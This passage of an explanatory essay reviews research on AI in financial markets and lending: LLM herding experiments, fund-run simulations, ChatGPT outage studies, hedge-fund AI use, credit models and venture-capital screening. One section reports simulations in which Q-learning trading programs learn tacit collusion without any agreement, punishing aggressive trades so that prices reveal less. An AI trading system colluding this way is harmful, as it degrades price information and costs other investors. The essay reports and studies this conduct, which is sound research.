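Galanis's agents had to combine the information themselves, but in an experiment by two Federal Reserve economists, the program that set prices did most of the combining. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 study of herding among 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with LLMs (two versions of Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro).

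An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader in turn received a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and could buy, sell or do nothing. After each trade, the program reset the price to the asset's expected value given all the trades so far. Because the price already included what earlier trades revealed, traders should always have followed their own signals. The models fully followed their signals in 61% of decisions, and the professionals did in 46%.

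In another version, the program allowed for an 85% chance that there had been no news and the asset was worth 50, so it adjusted the price slowly. Traders with a signal knew there had been news, so after several purchases in a row they could do better by buying even with a bad signal, as in an information cascade. The models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. Herding would have been the better choice in just over a third of the models' decisions, but they never herded.

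In this version, following one's own signal was often a mistake, although Hansen and Lee call it "rational". In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, the models valued the asset from the signal alone, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. In one round of the first version, selling had pushed the price down to 15.52, and an agent with a bad signal bought because it valued the asset at 30. Under the experiment's formula, a bad signal at that price implies a value of about 7.3, so the agent should have sold.

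Galanis's agents had the same weakness. They used their own information but learned too little from other traders. This matters less when a program combines the trades. If each trader acts on its own signal, its information reaches the price and a cascade can't start. The price may then reflect more information than any one trader uses, though the traders lose money by ignoring one another.

The models did herd when the prompt told them at which moments theory favoured it. With this prompt, herding was the better choice in 82% of decisions, and the models herded in 47%. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Because the prompt told them when to herd, this doesn't show that aiming for profit makes a model herd. The models' behaviour hardly changed when Hansen and Lee only told them to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's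 profits. But a firm that tunes its agents for profit would have good reason to teach them when to follow others.

The colours of the signals also affected decisions. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. When red meant good and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision the wrong way round, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. All four models are now old, so current models may not make this mistake.

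### Runs on a fund

LLMs decide by reasoning about a description of the situation. Other trading programs use reinforcement learning to find a strategy by trial and error. In a simple form called Q-learning, the program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. It usually picks the action with the best record and occasionally tries another at random.

*Ex Machina*, a May 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares the two kinds of AI as investors in a fund. Each investor can withdraw early or stay. Everyone should withdraw if the fund's investments are weak and stay if they are strong. In between, it makes sense to do whatever the others do, because early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets cheaply, which hurts those who stay.

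In that middle range, the Q-learners settled on a clear cutoff and acted together. LLMs with identical prompts formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some withdrew and some stayed, and the number that withdrew was hard to predict.

The researchers then added a risk that the fund's investments would fail, without changing the average return. The LLMs compared expected values and mostly behaved as before. The Q-learners began to withdraw even when the investments were strong and staying would have paid better. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". A program that loses money by staying becomes less likely to stay again, so it rarely learns that the loss was unusual.

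A discussion of the study published by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes a trade-off in which LLMs bring more stability but less predictability, while Q-learners bring more coordination but more risk. This trade-off applies to the versions in which every investor could see how strong the fund was. When investors received slightly different private signals about the fund's strength, the LLMs became more consistent and withdrew at about the point that theory predicts. An investor with a bad signal could infer that others had probably received bad signals too. When the LLMs had all seen the same facts, their disagreement came from guesses about one another rather than from differences in knowledge.

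### Traders that learn to hold back

Even a trader who understands her information perfectly may not want to trade on all of it. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price:

| What they do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $108 | $16,000 each |
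| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $106 | $18,000 each |
| Only one holds back | 3,000 and 4,500 | $107.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Both traders earn more if they both buy less, but the price then reflects only half of what they know instead of two-thirds. Each is also tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Human traders would normally need an agreement to resist that temptation, and regulators look for evidence of such agreements.

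Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that Q-learning programs can collude without an agreement. The programs received information about an asset's value and traded repeatedly in a simulated market, alongside random traders and investors who ignored news. They could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and prices became less informative.

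The programs reached this outcome in two ways. When there was little random trading, they learned a form of punishment. They held back as long as prices moved only moderately in response to news, but after a large move they all traded aggressively for a while. A program that bought too much would lose its extra profit in the next few rounds. This works only if the price is informative enough to reveal when a program has traded too much. The programs therefore relied on informative prices to coordinate, and their coordination made prices less informative.

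When there was a lot of random trading, programs held back from large orders because of something like the hot stove effect. Large orders have more variable results. If one did badly by chance, the program often stopped placing them and never learned that they were profitable on average. Good luck had a less lasting effect, because the program kept placing large orders until its estimate of their profitability came back down. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". He notes that the programs did not collude at moderate levels of random trading.

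The price is equally uninformative whether or not we call the traders' behaviour collusion. The columnist Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that there can be no collusion without an agreement. He has a point about the word, and it may matter in court.

It is harder to know how far the result applies outside the simulation. In the March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues gave every speculator the same algorithm with the same settings. They say this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because a program has no awareness of being in a laboratory. Even so, the simulated market is much simpler than a real one. The model fixes the number of informed traders, whereas in a real market anyone else who discovered that the $106 share was worth $112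 could buy it. When informed traders hold back, they leave a larger reward for outsiders who do their own research.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, gives the programs the ability to plan ahead in a market that includes investors who buy whatever has been rising. When there are enough of these investors, the programs learn to buy together, pushing the price above the asset's value, and then to sell together as these investors buy. The price moves too far before coming back, whereas in the first paper it moved too little in response to good news. Both results come from simulations of reinforcement learners, and neither shows that LLM agents trading shares today behave this way.

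If a chip maker's share price rose, its managers would then have trouble telling whether investors had learned something or programs were attracting followers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues more broadly that prices become harder to interpret because AI agents can learn how people respond, while people may be unable to understand how the agents decide. His argument is theoretical, but it identifies a condition that makes prices more useful and that Hayek could take for granted, namely that people have a rough idea of why others buy and sell.

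### Who collected the facts?

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the information for free. Galanis's agents received correct facts in their prompts and knew who held the other facts. Hansen and Lee's agents received a signal with a stated accuracy of 70%, and the speculators in Dou and colleagues' market began each period with information about the asset. AI traders generally used their own information well, and when it was enough to answer the question, the stronger LLMs made almost no errors. But the experiments can't show whether anyone would have collected the information if the researchers hadn't supplied it.

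Suppose three agents trade the chip maker's shares after reading the same public reports. In the easy version of Galanis's market, their situation is like all three agents getting the first fact and nobody getting the other two. The price would go to 0.75 and stay there. Better reasoning wouldn't help the agents infer the other two facts, because the price wouldn't reflect them.

An AI agent could probably make good use of the student's count of recreational vehicles, but someone would still have to pay for the counting.

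Goldstein expects people to stay in the market for this reason. In work still in progress, he and his colleagues assume that people have sources of information that algorithms lack, and that algorithms are better at learning from prices. In the early theoretical results on his slides, people may keep an advantage in many cases. The assumption about learning from prices fits programs trained on market data better than it fits the LLMs in the other experiments. People will keep their advantage only if they can earn enough from what they find, and Weller's evidence suggests that fast programs may take part of that profit.

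A more informative experiment would charge agents for each fact and let them decide whether to buy it before trading. Galanis cites his own related work, which finds that markets become more accurate when additional information costs less. The number of facts the AI agents bought would matter as much as the final price. Agents that are very good at learning from prices might buy fewer facts than agents that are bad at it, as in the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox.

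## What has AI use done to real markets so far?

In a laboratory market, researchers know which traders are AI models and what information each one has. Real trading records show each purchase and its time, but not whether the buyer consulted ChatGPT first. Comparing AI users with non-users helps little, because the two groups would probably trade differently even without AI. Several research teams have therefore studied trading during ChatGPT outages.

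### Trading without ChatGPT

A ChatGPT outage caused by a software fault has nothing to do with a chip maker's profits, so if investors trade differently during the outage than at the same hour on earlier days, the most likely reason is that they lost access to ChatGPT. On March 20, 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 p.m. New York time and stayed down until after the stock market closed. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) compared each five-minute interval that afternoon with the same interval on the previous five trading days, excluding March 15 because ChatGPT had also failed that day.

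The full study covers 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 and 2,340 American companies. During outages, retail investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%. They made about four fewer trades per company in each five-minute interval, compared with the usual 65. So some people were using ChatGPT to decide on trades within the hour. The method can't detect anyone who asked ChatGPT in the evening and placed the order the next day, which may be how more careful investors use it.

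Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, but the evidence is indirect because the study didn't ask investors what they believed. It infers disagreement from unusually high trading volume, on the reasoning that people who agree about a share have little reason to trade it. Three such measures of disagreement rose during ChatGPT outages. But retail trading fell during the same outages, so either other investors traded more or the rise came from how the measures adjust for normal volume.

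Share prices within an industry also moved together less during ChatGPT outages. A single common movement explained 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 20.8% normally. A more direct test of whether ChatGPT leads retail investors to the same side of the market is whether their trading becomes less one-sided during outages. The study found no significant change. The balance between buying and selling did fluctuate more during outages, which fits the idea that ChatGPT steadies it, but this is a weaker sign of shared beliefs.

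WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) offers some better evidence that retail investors follow a common signal. It describes research comparing investors' trades with AI-generated sentiment scores. Retail trades began to follow these scores almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped following them during ChatGPT outages. Professional short sellers had been trading in line with the scores for years, so retail investors may have been catching up with a view that professionals already held.

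Xiaoxue He's study found that prices were about 9% less volatile during ChatGPT outages. The part of price movements specific to each company fell by 12.1%, the part shared across an industry by 20.6%, and the part shared by the whole market by 27.5%. A person who owns many shares is largely protected when investors make independent mistakes about different companies, but not when their mistakes move all shares at once. The study argues that ChatGPT turns the first kind of mistake into the second.

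The 27.5% fall in market volatility is hard to rely on. Market-wide volatility is the same for every company, so for this question the study's 1.56 million observations amount to only 21 outages and about a hundred comparison days, and a few unusual days can matter a great deal. The comparison days for March 20 were March 13, 14, 16 and 17, the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when fear of more bank failures shook the market. Almost any afternoon would have looked calm beside them, and this one outage supplies nearly a tenth of the study's outage time. Xiaoxue He checked that the fall in retail trading did not depend on days with scheduled economic announcements, but that check does not cover unscheduled events such as bank panics. It would also be surprising if a 5.6% fall in small investors' trading removed more than a quarter of the market's volatility.

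### One set of facts, two readings

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used the same method to study eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023 and came to a much more favourable conclusion. Two articles from their university report that total trading volume fell by roughly 10% (Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*) and roughly 6% (Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*). According to Chong, the fall began only about 30 minutes into an outage and was larger among institutions than among retail investors. The delay suggests that people used ChatGPT to understand news rather than to place orders, since they could keep trading for a while on what they had already read. Trading also fell more in companies that had just published news.

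Both studies found that trades moved prices less during outages and that prices were less volatile. They disagree about why:

| During outages | Xiaoxue He's reading | Cheng, Lin and Zhao's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trades moved prices less | Small investors went back to buying after falls and selling after rises, which gave others someone to trade with | Fewer traders knew something that others didn't |
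| Prices were less volatile | Fewer people overreacted to the same thing | Less new information reached prices |

The second reading is that ChatGPT helps some traders understand the news first. A dealer who sells the chip maker's shares to someone with better information will lose money, so dealers raise their prices faster after each purchase when many buyers seem well informed. Trades should then move prices more while ChatGPT is working, even though nobody is making a mistake.

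Suppose the chip maker reports good results and its shares jump from $100 to $106 within ten minutes, when without ChatGPT the rise would have taken all afternoon. ChatGPT makes the first hour more volatile whether or not $106 is the right price. If the shares are still at $106 on Friday, investors learned faster, but if they are back at $103, investors overreacted.

A test of this kind by Xiaoxue He gives the harmful reading some support. While ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by retail investors came before lower prices over the next 15 minutes but higher prices three to five days later, so the selling had been excessive. This reversal weakened or disappeared during outages. But most of the outage estimates barely meet the loosest common threshold for statistical significance, and the pattern appears only for selling. In figures He presented in June 2026, retail buying during outages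 did worse over the next three days than buying while ChatGPT was working, which on its own would suggest that ChatGPT helps buyers. That is one result out of seven time horizons and may be chance, but the same is true of some of the selling results.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) also studied long-run effects. They measured how far each company's trading volume fell when ChatGPT failed, and used this to estimate how much its investors relied on AI. Companies with more AI-assisted trading had more informative prices over the long run. This is useful evidence, but eight outages give a noisy estimate for any one company. Companies whose trading falls most also tend to have more short-term institutional owners, who may have made prices more informative in other ways.

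The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A fund that uses AI to read a hundred-page filing can make the chip maker's share price more accurate over the following year, even if small investors using the same tool oversell the stock for three days after bad news. The studies do disagree about what lower volatility during an outage means, and more outages of the same kind probably won't settle that question.

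Timing may also matter. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI adds information to investors' orders but also makes their errors more alike. As more investors adopt AI, prices first become more accurate and then less so. Data from ChatGPT outages fit the first part of this pattern, because prices adjusted more slowly when ChatGPT was down. The gains were largest around October 2023, about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. All eight outages in the study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao came before that date, while Xiaoxue He's data run to the end of 2024. The later decline has other possible explanations, though. By 2024 many investors had moved to rival AI models, so ChatGPT outages would have been a less accurate measure of AI use.

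Qiang Cheng, one of the researchers, cautions that the benefit may not last. He told Lee that he and his colleagues found it when relatively few people traded with ChatGPT, and that if nearly everyone used one tool there would "only be one voice in the market". Someone who saw that the tool was wrong could in theory profit, he said, but the other 98% might not listen.

### Longer interruptions and real questions

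In spring 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month, far longer than the hours an outage lasts. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who followed the same companies. A summary by the asset manager Mirova reports that the number of forecasts fell by 29% and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, whereas Xiaoxue He's study found that the gap narrowed during outages.

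These results may both be right. When ChatGPT fails for two hours, traders who rely on it trade less, and dealers have less to fear from the rest. When it is unavailable for a month, analysts publish less, so investors know less about each company and dealers have more reason to be cautious. If so, outages are a poor guide to the effects of having AI permanently or losing it for good.

Investors can also switch to another model when ChatGPT is down, so its outages alone would understate the influence of AI in general. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic designed *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (2026) partly to address this problem. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they use failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025, and separate failures of one company's model from simultaneous failures of several. They look at outages that coincide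 with company news and last beyond the market's close, and compare each share's later performance with that of similar shares. Slower reactions to news when several models fail would suggest that AI helps prices adjust, while smaller reactions that need no later correction would suggest that AI causes overreaction. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once for part of a trading day in early September 2026. A few more days like that would provide a much better test than outages of ChatGPT alone.

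The outage studies had no data on what investors asked. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) used records of real questions and answers from an AI platform. Heavier use went with more informed trading but also with higher trading costs, a combination that fits the more favourable reading. The answers were also more positive about shares that rose on the same day. One of the researchers, Professor Wu, told CUHK Business School that AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment" and does not influence trading independently. That can still do harm, because a customer who asks whether the chip maker is a good buy may mistake what other investors already think for a second opinion.

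### When the models disagree

Similarity among each model's users would matter less if the models disagreed with one another. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave six models the same headlines about American companies from 2023 and 2024. One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there instead. Four models rated this as good for the share price the next day, while OpenAI's and Google's rated it as bad. When asked about the next month, OpenAI's and Google's models switched to "good", one of the others switched to "bad", and the remaining three answered that they didn't know.

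When the models disagreed about a headline by one standard deviation more than usual, trading volume was 4.6% higher the next day, and the shares lost an extra 0.12% over the rest of the week. A standard explanation is that when people disagree and betting against a share is difficult, optimists set the price, so it starts too high and then falls. Large companies' share prices also reacted more slowly to earnings news when the models disagreed about it.

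So variety among models seems to have made prices less accurate, at least for a few days. Headlines that AI models disagree about probably confuse people too, and that alone could explain the extra trading and the slow reaction. But a ChatGPT outage wouldn't make a headline less confusing, and the link between disagreement and later returns was 67% weaker during outages. That is fairly good evidence that some investors were acting on the models' output. Agreement isn't necessarily better, because if all six models had misread the AMC headline in the same way, the price might have moved quickly to the wrong level.

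### Hedge funds with their own models

Professional investors who build their own AI seem less alike than their competitors. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, classified 7,896 American hedge funds by their strategy descriptions. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if it named specific AI techniques for making predictions and trading signals. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study, reports that the average correlation between two AI-driven funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 between two other funds.

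By the formula for correlated judges, a very large group of the AI-driven funds would spread risk about as well as 48 independent funds, and an equally large group of the other funds about as well as eight. But these figures come from correlations between the funds' returns, which can be low even when the funds make the same errors. Two funds can share a mistaken belief about chip makers and still have unrelated returns if one mostly trades currencies. Low correlation in ordinary months also doesn't rule out a week like one in August 2007, when one fund had to sell and others found out that they owned the same shares.

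This result also calls for caution because the August 2025 version of the paper reported the opposite, with AI funds showing "greater comovement" than other funds. The reversal between drafts means the result depends on choices about data or method. AI-driven funds are also a small group, making up 2.7% of the sample in 2023 and managing about $12 billion in 2024.

The AI-driven funds earned about half a percentage point a month more than other funds before 2017 but had no detectable advantage afterwards. Early adopters lost their lead too. They outperformed funds without AI run by the same firm by about 0.35 points a month, so the technology probably contributed to their higher returns. Competition for the same opportunities is a natural explanation for the decline, though the low correlations are some evidence against the simplest version, in which the AI funds all crowded into the same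 trades.

Even if the 2026 figures are right, they are weak evidence about millions of people who use one chatbot. Most of the study period came before ChatGPT. Also, a hedge fund earns nothing by reaching the same conclusion as its rivals at the same time, so it pays for unusual data, trains its own models and keeps them secret. A retail investor who asks a chatbot about the chip maker has no such reason to differ from other investors, and usually can't see what it told them. Hedge funds that start using the public chatbots fall between these two cases.

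In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT read transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. They then tested how much its reading helped to explain each hedge fund's trades, beyond what ordinary financial data could. By this measure, 21% of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. Funds that relied on it heavily earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than funds that relied on it little. The study found no significant gains for other investment companies or for small or young hedge funds. An earlier version of the paper used ChatGPT outages to support the claim that AI caused the gains.

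The measure has a weakness, because a good analyst who listens to the same call may reach the same view as ChatGPT without using it. The 2022 figure also looks high. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, although OpenAI had offered the underlying model to developers since March. A survey of fund managers showed a similar rise over time, so the trend is more believable than the exact levels.

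This measure is also relevant to monoculture, because it counts a fund as a user if its trades resemble one model's reading of company calls. The rise from 21% to nearly 60% therefore means that many more funds were trading partly in line with a single signal. Yet Sheng and colleagues also found that hedge funds' use of AI made prices more efficient, though at first it widened the gap between what informed and uninformed investors knew. Greater efficiency is what we should expect when a shared signal is mostly right, but this finding leaves open what happens when the signal is wrong.

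### A simulation that looks like data

Evidence that institutions' portfolios have become more alike still seems to be missing. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports a 42% rise in similarity between 2013 and 2024, but Meng and Chen apparently did not measure it in institutions' SEC filings. The paper presents the figure alongside a count of 99.5 million holdings that institutions reported to the SEC, and one caption describes the similarity of portfolios "from SEC Form 13F filings".

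The 42% comes from a simulation. Meng and Chen generated artificial portfolios whose overall statistics matched those of the real filings, then varied how many institutions used AI. Average similarity rose from 0.21 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical. It rose 58% among AI users and 19% among the rest. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their evidence relies on simulations, and the abstract calls the convergence "simulated". Real institutions' portfolios may also have converged, but the paper doesn't show that they did.

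Meng and Chen's finding that differences between AI funds' returns shrink also comes from a simulation, and Chen, Sialm and Xu's latest results from real funds suggest the opposite. Meng and Chen's theory that AI users wear out profitable signals faster as their numbers grow is consistent with real AI funds losing their lead after 2017. Their estimate that a signal now loses half its value in 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI, comes from their model and the values they chose for it. Their paper also reports a real trend, that institutions' filings mention AI over 50 times as often as in 2013, but this is only evidence about what institutions write.

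### From prices to factories

Huang and You (2026), in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, come closest to studying where capital goes. They found that mutual funds that adopt AI gather more information about companies' near-term results and less about their long-term prospects. As a result, share prices reveal more about the next few earnings reports but less about the long term, which makes them less useful to companies deciding what to invest in. Companies' investment followed their share prices less closely when AI-using funds owned more of their shares.

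This could explain how researchers can find that AI makes prices more informative while the information that matters for investment gets scarcer. A model that predicts the chip maker's next quarterly profit from its published accounts makes the share price more informative, but whether the $8 billion factory is a good investment depends on demand years from now. A weaker link between share prices and investment isn't proof of worse investment, though, because the company's managers may be right to ignore a price that mostly reflects next quarter's expected profit.

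These studies measure trading volume, volatility, how prices respond to news, and investors' returns. None measures whether capital went to better or worse uses, and high returns don't show that it went to better ones, because a fund can earn them just by buying from someone who reads the news more slowly. To measure how well capital was used, researchers would have to identify companies that raised more money, or raised it more cheaply, because AI-guided investors liked them. They would then have to compare the earnings from those companies' new factories and products with the earnings from those of similar companies that AI-guided investors overlooked. That takes much longer than watching prices for five days. For example, a chip factory that a company approved in 2023, when the outage studies begin, may not yet have completed a full year of production.

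## What is lost when models decide on loans, start-ups and grants?

Lending provides better evidence than the stock market on how well models choose, because the results come sooner. A customer who buys on credit can miss a payment within a month, while a chip factory takes years to succeed or fail. Each judgment also matters more in lending, because a bank's mistake about a bakery isn't diluted by other people's judgments, as it would be in a market price.

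### Why a loan officer stops visiting

Part of what a loan officer knows is soft information, which loses its value when she reduces it to numbers and passes it on. After years of dealing with a baker, she may believe that he is honest and careful. She can write this in a report, but her superiors can't check it, and they know that an officer who wants more money to lend would write the same about anyone.

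The economist Jeremy Stein studied how this affects an officer's willingness to find things out. His paper *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000, published in final form in 2002) compares a small bank whose officer controls the money with a large one whose head office can move it elsewhere. His sample returns for small loans are as follows.

A loan officer has $160,000 to lend and two applicants, a bakery and a garage. Each could use $80,000 or the full amount, and each is as likely to be strong as weak. An $80,000 loan earns the bank $8,000 if the business is strong and $4,000 if it is weak. Lending all $160,000 to one strong business earns $15,200. If the officer knows nothing more, she splits the money. If she visits and finds one strong business and one weak one, she lends everything to the strong one, and the bank earns $15,200 instead of $12,000. Exactly one of the two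 is strong half the time, so her visits are worth $1,600 on average.

Now a head office takes charge of the money for both Little Rock and Tulsa. It can't tell one business from another, but it can tell when both applicants in a town are strong, and if only one town has such a pair, that town gets all the money. There is a one in four chance that Tulsa has two strong applicants. If it does, the officer in Little Rock has nothing to lend to her one good applicant, and her visits are wasted. This possibility reduces the average value of her visits to $1,200. She gets only a small part of that value herself, so the reduction may be enough to stop her from visiting businesses.

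| Who controls the money | Do the officers visit? | Bank's average profit from both towns, before the cost of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Each officer | Yes | $27,200 |
| Head office | Yes | $27,800 |
| Head office | No | $25,400 |

Head office control works best if loan officers keep visiting borrowers. If that control makes them stop, the bank would have earned more without it. Stein proved that this outcome is possible but not inevitable, and it depends on how easily officers lose interest.

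In Stein's framework, the head office still leaves loan officers some money to lend as they see fit. If an AI model makes every loan, officers have no money to lend, and the framework then implies that they gain nothing from knowledge they can't prove.

The result reverses for information that head office can check. Officers then compete for money by producing evidence, and with Stein's sample returns, their incentive to do research can be about ten times as strong as when they run their own banks. Head office could check an officer's report of the school across from the bakery by looking up the building permit, but it could not verify the baker's honesty. An LLM that reads officers' notes makes it easier for local knowledge to reach headquarters, but doesn't by itself make that knowledge verifiable. Stein also expected officers in large organisations to spend too much time on documents and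 too little on learning what they can't document.

Bank mergers fit this theory. When large banks bought small ones, they cut lending to small businesses, and the loans they cut seem to have been profitable on average. But large banks may also have had better uses for the money.

### Models that learn from other people's screening

A model's accuracy can depend on soft information that the model never receives. Suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for mortgages, and 20 of them would default. Loan officers interview everyone and turn away 15 of those 20. The bank's records then show 85 loans and five defaults, or about 6%, so a model that learns from the records will treat this score as fairly safe. If the bank relies on the model and drops the interviews, all 100 applicants get mortgages and 20 default.

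In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue that as American lenders sold more of their subprime mortgages, which went to people with weak credit, they had less reason to learn about borrowers through interviews. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime mortgages to investors in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. The investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer had learned in an interview, so they wouldn't pay for that information.

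Interest rates changed as this explanation predicts. In 1997 the credit score and the relative size of the loan explained about 3% of the variation in the rates that borrowers paid, and by 2006 they explained almost 50%. Among borrowers with the same low score, rates also became more alike, as though lenders no longer knew much else about them.

Rajan and his co-authors fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. It predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. Its prediction for 2006 loans was 25.5 percentage points too low.

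Falling house prices, the obvious alternative explanation, account for much of the failure. Updating the model every year reduced the error for 2006 loans to 15.1 points, and adding later house prices, which no lender could have known, reduced it to 6.1. But house prices don't explain the errors on loans from 2004 and earlier, because prices were still rising when many of those borrowers defaulted. From 2003 the errors were also larger for borrowers who had provided few documents, the people a lender would have learned most about from an interview. The loss of soft information is a plausible explanation, although nobody observed the information itself.

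Lenders may have ignored warning signs about borrowers as well as stopped looking for them. The published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), describes an incentive to make loans that rated well on what investors could see, even when other facts pointed to a worse borrower. If many lenders use one AI model, applicants and brokers will have a similar reason to learn what it fails to detect.

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) challenges the emphasis on loan sales. Kiefer and Mayock tested a standard statistical model and a machine-learning model on mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including ones that lenders had kept. Both models predicted defaults badly in later years, even after 2008, when private investors had almost stopped buying such loans. Kiefer and Mayock blame changes in the economy. For example, a small down payment is much riskier just before house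 prices fall than just before they rise. Training on both good and bad years made the standard model more stable but hardly helped the machine-learning model.

A model can therefore fail even when lenders still interview people. This doesn't show that losing interviews before 2008 was harmless, and lost interviews call for a different response than changes in the economy. More data from past recessions might help with economic changes, but no amount of past data can replace interviews that lenders no longer conduct.

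### When people can overrule the model

Suppliers often lend to business customers by letting them pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that used the same credit-scoring company, whose neural network recommended how much credit to give each customer. In December 2018 the company gave a random half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommendation, and invited them to use their private information. These suppliers shifted credit between customers without lending more in total, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

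Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement came mainly from customers that were private companies without social media accounts. The suppliers' adjustments made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, apparently because the machine already had enough information about them. One supplier's files included a customer's assurance that it would pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with credit from the start, a detail no financial statement would have contained.

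Extra discretion made the payment record worse where several suppliers competed for the same customer. Costello and colleagues suspect that suppliers knowingly took more risk to win business, and orders grew more among suppliers with the slider. The estimated difference in growth was 68%, which seems far too large for a slider to cause in two months. According to the abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), the slider's effects were stronger in competitive markets.

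Suppliers in both groups started from the machine's recommendation, and many could already depart from it. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of making departures easier, not how people compare with a machine. The scoring model dated from 2018, and a current model might find useful information about some of the companies that were opaque then.

People do worse when they make the whole decision. *Rise of the Machines*, a study of car loans with the same title as the earlier currency study, reports a randomised experiment at a large lender. Loans assessed by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than loans assessed by people. The algorithm and people did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complicated ones, where one might have expected their judgment to help most.

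Some of this gap may come from officers' motives rather than their knowledge, because it was wider near approval thresholds, where their interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. A 2021 presentation of *Rise of the Machines* cites evidence that loan officers sometimes manipulate recorded facts to get applications approved, and that automated lending can reduce discrimination. Removing officers' discretion may therefore give credit to people they would have wrongly refused.

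The two experiments are compatible because the suppliers could accept most of the machine's recommendations and change only those they had a reason to change, whereas the car lender's staff had to weigh everything themselves. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with evidence from small-business lending, where loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or help from the owner's family, and less when their own interests interfered with their decisions. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI.

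These studies test whether people have useful knowledge now, but Stein worried that they might stop collecting it. Over two months, suppliers could draw on what they had learned from years of dealing with customers. A lender that rarely let its staff overrule the model would probably see no loss in the first few months either.

### Unusual founders and unusual ideas

Models could help even venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies with few records to judge, because the funds' own judgment has large and predictable flaws. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, studied 121,936 French companies founded between 1998 and 2010. They trained a model on the first three groups of companies and tested it on the last. The data also covered companies that no fund had backed, so the researchers could see how the businesses that investors passed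 over turned out, which is usually hidden.

The funds chose fairly well. The typical company they backed ranked at the 83rd percentile for its predicted chance of a successful exit, when investors can sell their stake. But funds also backed some companies that predictably did badly and passed on others that predictably did well. Lyonnet and Stern estimate that the average return multiple would have been 40% higher if the funds had avoided the lower-ranked half of the companies they backed, and 50% higher if they had backed the model's top choices from the same industries and places.

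Long before human investors used the same software, they shared a tendency to overrate founders who looked like past successes. Such founders did succeed more often, but not by enough to explain how strongly funds preferred them. Graduates of elite schools were three times as likely to get money as their better prospects justified, founders in Paris twice as likely, and men 1.4 times as likely. A model given only a founder's gender, age and education could distinguish backed companies from unbacked ones about 60% of the time, against 50% by guessing.

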